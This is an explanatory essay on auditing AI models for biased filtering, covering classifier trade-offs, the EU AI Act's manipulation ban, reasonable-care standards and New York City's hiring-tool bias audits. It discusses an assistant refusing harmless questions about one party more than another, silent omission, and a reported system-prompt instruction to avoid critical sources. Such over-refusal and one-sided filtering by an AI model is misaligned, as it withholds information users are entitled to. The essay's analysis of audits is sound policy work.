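| | Weapons requests stopped | Refusals about Party A | Refusals about Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current classifier | 95 of 100 | 36 of 200 | 12 of 200 |
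| Alternative 1 | 95 of 100 | 15 of 200 | 12 of 200 |
| Alternative 2 | 80 of 100 | 14 of 200 | 12 of 200 |

The company has no good reason to reject Alternative 1, provided a larger test confirms the result. This test included only 100 weapons requests, so two classifiers that performed equally well on it could still differ by several points in ordinary use. The company could reasonably reject Alternative 2, because letting through 15 more weapons requests is a lot to accept for 22 political answers.

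Alternatives are easier to find for an assistant than for a hiring system. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* warns that once most employers use AI, a claimant may struggle to argue that a system without AI would meet the employer's needs. Someone auditing an assistant can propose changing a filter or an instruction without having to propose replacing the assistant.

If the system prompt caused the gap, the company would have to explain why the line names one party. It could not plausibly claim to be avoiding controversy, since the assistant discusses Party B's donors. A court order against repeating one allegation would justify part of the line, but the less restrictive alternative would be an instruction covering only that allegation. If the training data caused the gap, the company might honestly not know why it exists, which would end an inquiry into intent. Under burden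 shifting, the gap would remain unjustified and the company would have to reduce it, but nobody would have to call the company dishonest.

Under this procedure, the auditor does not have to prove intent before seeing any internal evidence. But someone must be able to make the company respond. A regulator or a large buyer may have that power, while a university researcher can only publish the gap and hope the company explains it.

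### The EU AI Act: "the objective, or the effect"

The EU's AI Act combines the two standards in one sentence. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative AI systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, so a regulator can prove either one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the article into four conditions:

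1. Someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

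All four conditions must hold, and the technique must plausibly cause the distorted behaviour, which in turn must plausibly cause the harm.

The word "purposefully" in the second condition seems to reintroduce intent. The Commission reads it as describing the technique, which must be designed to undermine people's free choices or "objectively aim" to do so. On this reading, the ban covers a system that manipulates people without any human intending it, for example because it was trained on many instances of manipulation. Companies could object that this leaves "purposefully" with little meaning. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

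The assistant that refuses more questions about Party A would probably not breach the article. Its refusals are open, so they are hard to describe as subliminal or deceptive. Silent omission comes closer to a breach, since the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include drawing attention to some content so that people do not notice other content. Even then, a regulator would need evidence about what users decided, and an auditor who collects only the assistant's answers does not have it.

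The harm condition is another obstacle. A recital, or explanatory passage, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* refers in particular to serious effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. A patient who takes an unsuitable drug because an assistant steered attention away from its side effects might suffer such harm, but it is less obvious that a voter who never learns about a party's donors does.

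A company that breaches the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says the bans should be read narrowly, partly because the fines are so high. The article is therefore a poor general test for filtering, but its wording shows that a law can accept proof of either intent or effect if its other conditions are strict.

### Reasonable care and substantiated claims

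Under a duty of reasonable care, the auditor examines the company's precautions. For the assistant in the example, the auditor would ask whether anyone tested matched political questions before launch, who reviewed changes to the system prompt, and what the company did when it found a gap. The largest services already face similar questions under the EU's Digital Services Act.

This approach treats honest mistakes fairly, but two companies with identical assistants can get different verdicts if one tested carefully and missed the problem while the other never tested for it. Users of both get the same 36 refusals. The auditor also has to judge whether the tests were good enough, which requires internal records, though not records of anyone's motives.

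ZwillGen proposes a standard of disclosure with substantiated claims, which holds a company to its own advertising. ZwillGen would also ask whether the company looked for potential harms and tried to reduce them. If the company advertises that its assistant treats all parties alike, refusal rates of 18% for one party and 6% for another are strong evidence against that claim. The auditor would ask which tests the company ran before making it.

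A company can comply by claiming less. The FTC would close this loophole with its implied promise, but a buyer can close it more simply by requiring a specific claim about refusal rates before signing.

A legislature could also require the operator of every large assistant to publish the assistant's refusal rates, without setting a maximum gap between them. New York City has tried something similar with hiring software.

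### New York City's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), each employer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

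The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of them. For a tool that gives scores, the ratios use the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires this measurement of effects but sets no minimum ratio. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under discrimination law.

Few employers seem to have taken part. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, or about 5% and 3%. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions such as a manager's. Two employers could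 therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot check how much weight an employer gives a score, so they cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding its results. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty.

The published audits have problems too. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central list. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

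An audit counts toward the 53% even if only one of its ratios is low, so that figure doesn't necessarily contradict *Null Compliance*, which found nearly all ratios above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues explain that the earlier reports contained 386 ratios in only 13 documents, about 30 each.

Missing information makes even the good results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, while another 50 applicants have not stated their sex. The ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8, which just passes. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far such missing answers could move a group's selection rate:

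lowest rate = selected ÷ (applied + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

If all 50 unknown applicants were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 27% (40 ÷ 150) to 60% (90 ÷ 150). With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed enough information could have been below 0.8. That share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

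Some audits did not measure real hiring. The law allows test data where an employer has too little history, and 16% of audit reports used it. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results gave no information about the tool. Another report used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Auditors may also pool results from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit containing little or none of its own data.

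Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and *Null Compliance* calculates a maximum of $547,500 a year for an employer. A discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost far more. In Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspect that employers publish favourable audits and withhold the others on legal advice. Nobody outside the companies knows how many unfavourable audits exist.

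The New York State Comptroller reviewed the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the department. The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

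Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits, describe the department's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to use its technical experts and to examine tools more closely, but refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to investigate every potential violation on the Comptroller's list.

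Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC. Levine has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. More staff would help with the problems the Comptroller found, but employers would still decide how much weight to give a score and therefore whether the law applies.

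A city or country that wanted similar audits of assistants could avoid several of these problems. It could use user counts to decide which companies to cover, as the Digital Services Act does, so that no company could exempt itself by describing its practices differently. An assistant's auditor also creates the data by asking questions, so the audit does not need applicants to state their race or sex. But the auditor must choose the questions, because a company might pick easy ones, much as some employers' auditors used convenient test data. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public archive, a standard format and version numbers for the tools. These would matter even more for assistants, which change far more often than once a year.

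### Objections to each approach

Critics of effect audits worry that companies will balance refusals artificially, for example by refusing 36 questions about each party. An auditor can prevent this from counting as an improvement by reporting total refusals beside the gap between the parties and rejecting any remedy that raises the total.

The auditor also does not need the assistant to give similar answers about both parties when the facts differ. If one party's treasurer has gone to prison, the assistant may say so without inventing a scandal for the other. Matched questions measure whether users can get the information, whichever party it embarrasses.

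Reducing a disparity can also make a system more accurate. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition systems, which worked well on white men and worse on women and people with darker skin. Better training data improved the results for those groups. The example is less helpful for politics, because an answer about tax policy often can't be judged right or wrong the way a face match can. It fits refusals better, since refusing a harmless factual question is usually an error.

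The worry about safety is harder to answer. A company that expects bad publicity from a refusal gap might loosen a weapons classifier too far. The second step of burden shifting gives the company a defence, and a confidential review can keep the classifier's weak points from attackers. Even so, the company may give political refusals too much weight because they are easier to count than rare disasters. An auditor can reduce this pressure by testing safety performance in the same audit, as in the comparison of classifiers above.

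An intent audit would have missed the training skew and the faulty classifier. It would also have missed most of the disparities measured in real assistants, because the researchers had no evidence of anyone's purpose. Nobody has counted how much harmful filtering is deliberate, so we don't know whether intent audits miss most of it, but they clearly miss whatever companies cause by accident or leave unrecorded.

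An auditor who reads the system prompt can catch filtering that is too narrow for an effect audit to detect. Suppose the prompt told the assistant to hide one scandal involving Party A, and only one of the 200 questions touched on it. The assistant might refuse 13 questions about Party A instead of 12, a difference no statistical test could distinguish from chance. The auditor would find the instruction immediately by reading the prompt, which is how users found Grok's instruction about sources critical of Musk and Trump. An effect audit should therefore include a request for the system prompt even where the refusal rates look equal.

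Burden shifting leaves the auditor to decide which reasons are good. Two auditors could agree that the classifier blocked 20 harmless answers but disagree about whether stopping weapons requests was worth it. American and European regulators disagreed similarly over Google's search results. An auditor can narrow the disagreement by publishing a list of acceptable reasons in advance, which might include protecting private information but not pleasing an owner or advertiser. Judging whether a filter serves its stated reason depends more on evidence than on the auditor's values.

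Someone would still have to write the list and decide how many lost answers to accept in exchange for a safety measure. That is a serious problem if the auditor is an American government agency and the subject is politics, because *Moody v. NetChoice* suggests that a state may not adjust private speech to improve the balance of opinion. A private buyer, such as a newspaper or a university, faces no such limit. It could publish its list, ask for the matched tests before signing a contract, and repeat them after each model update. The company could refuse these terms, but it would lose the contract.
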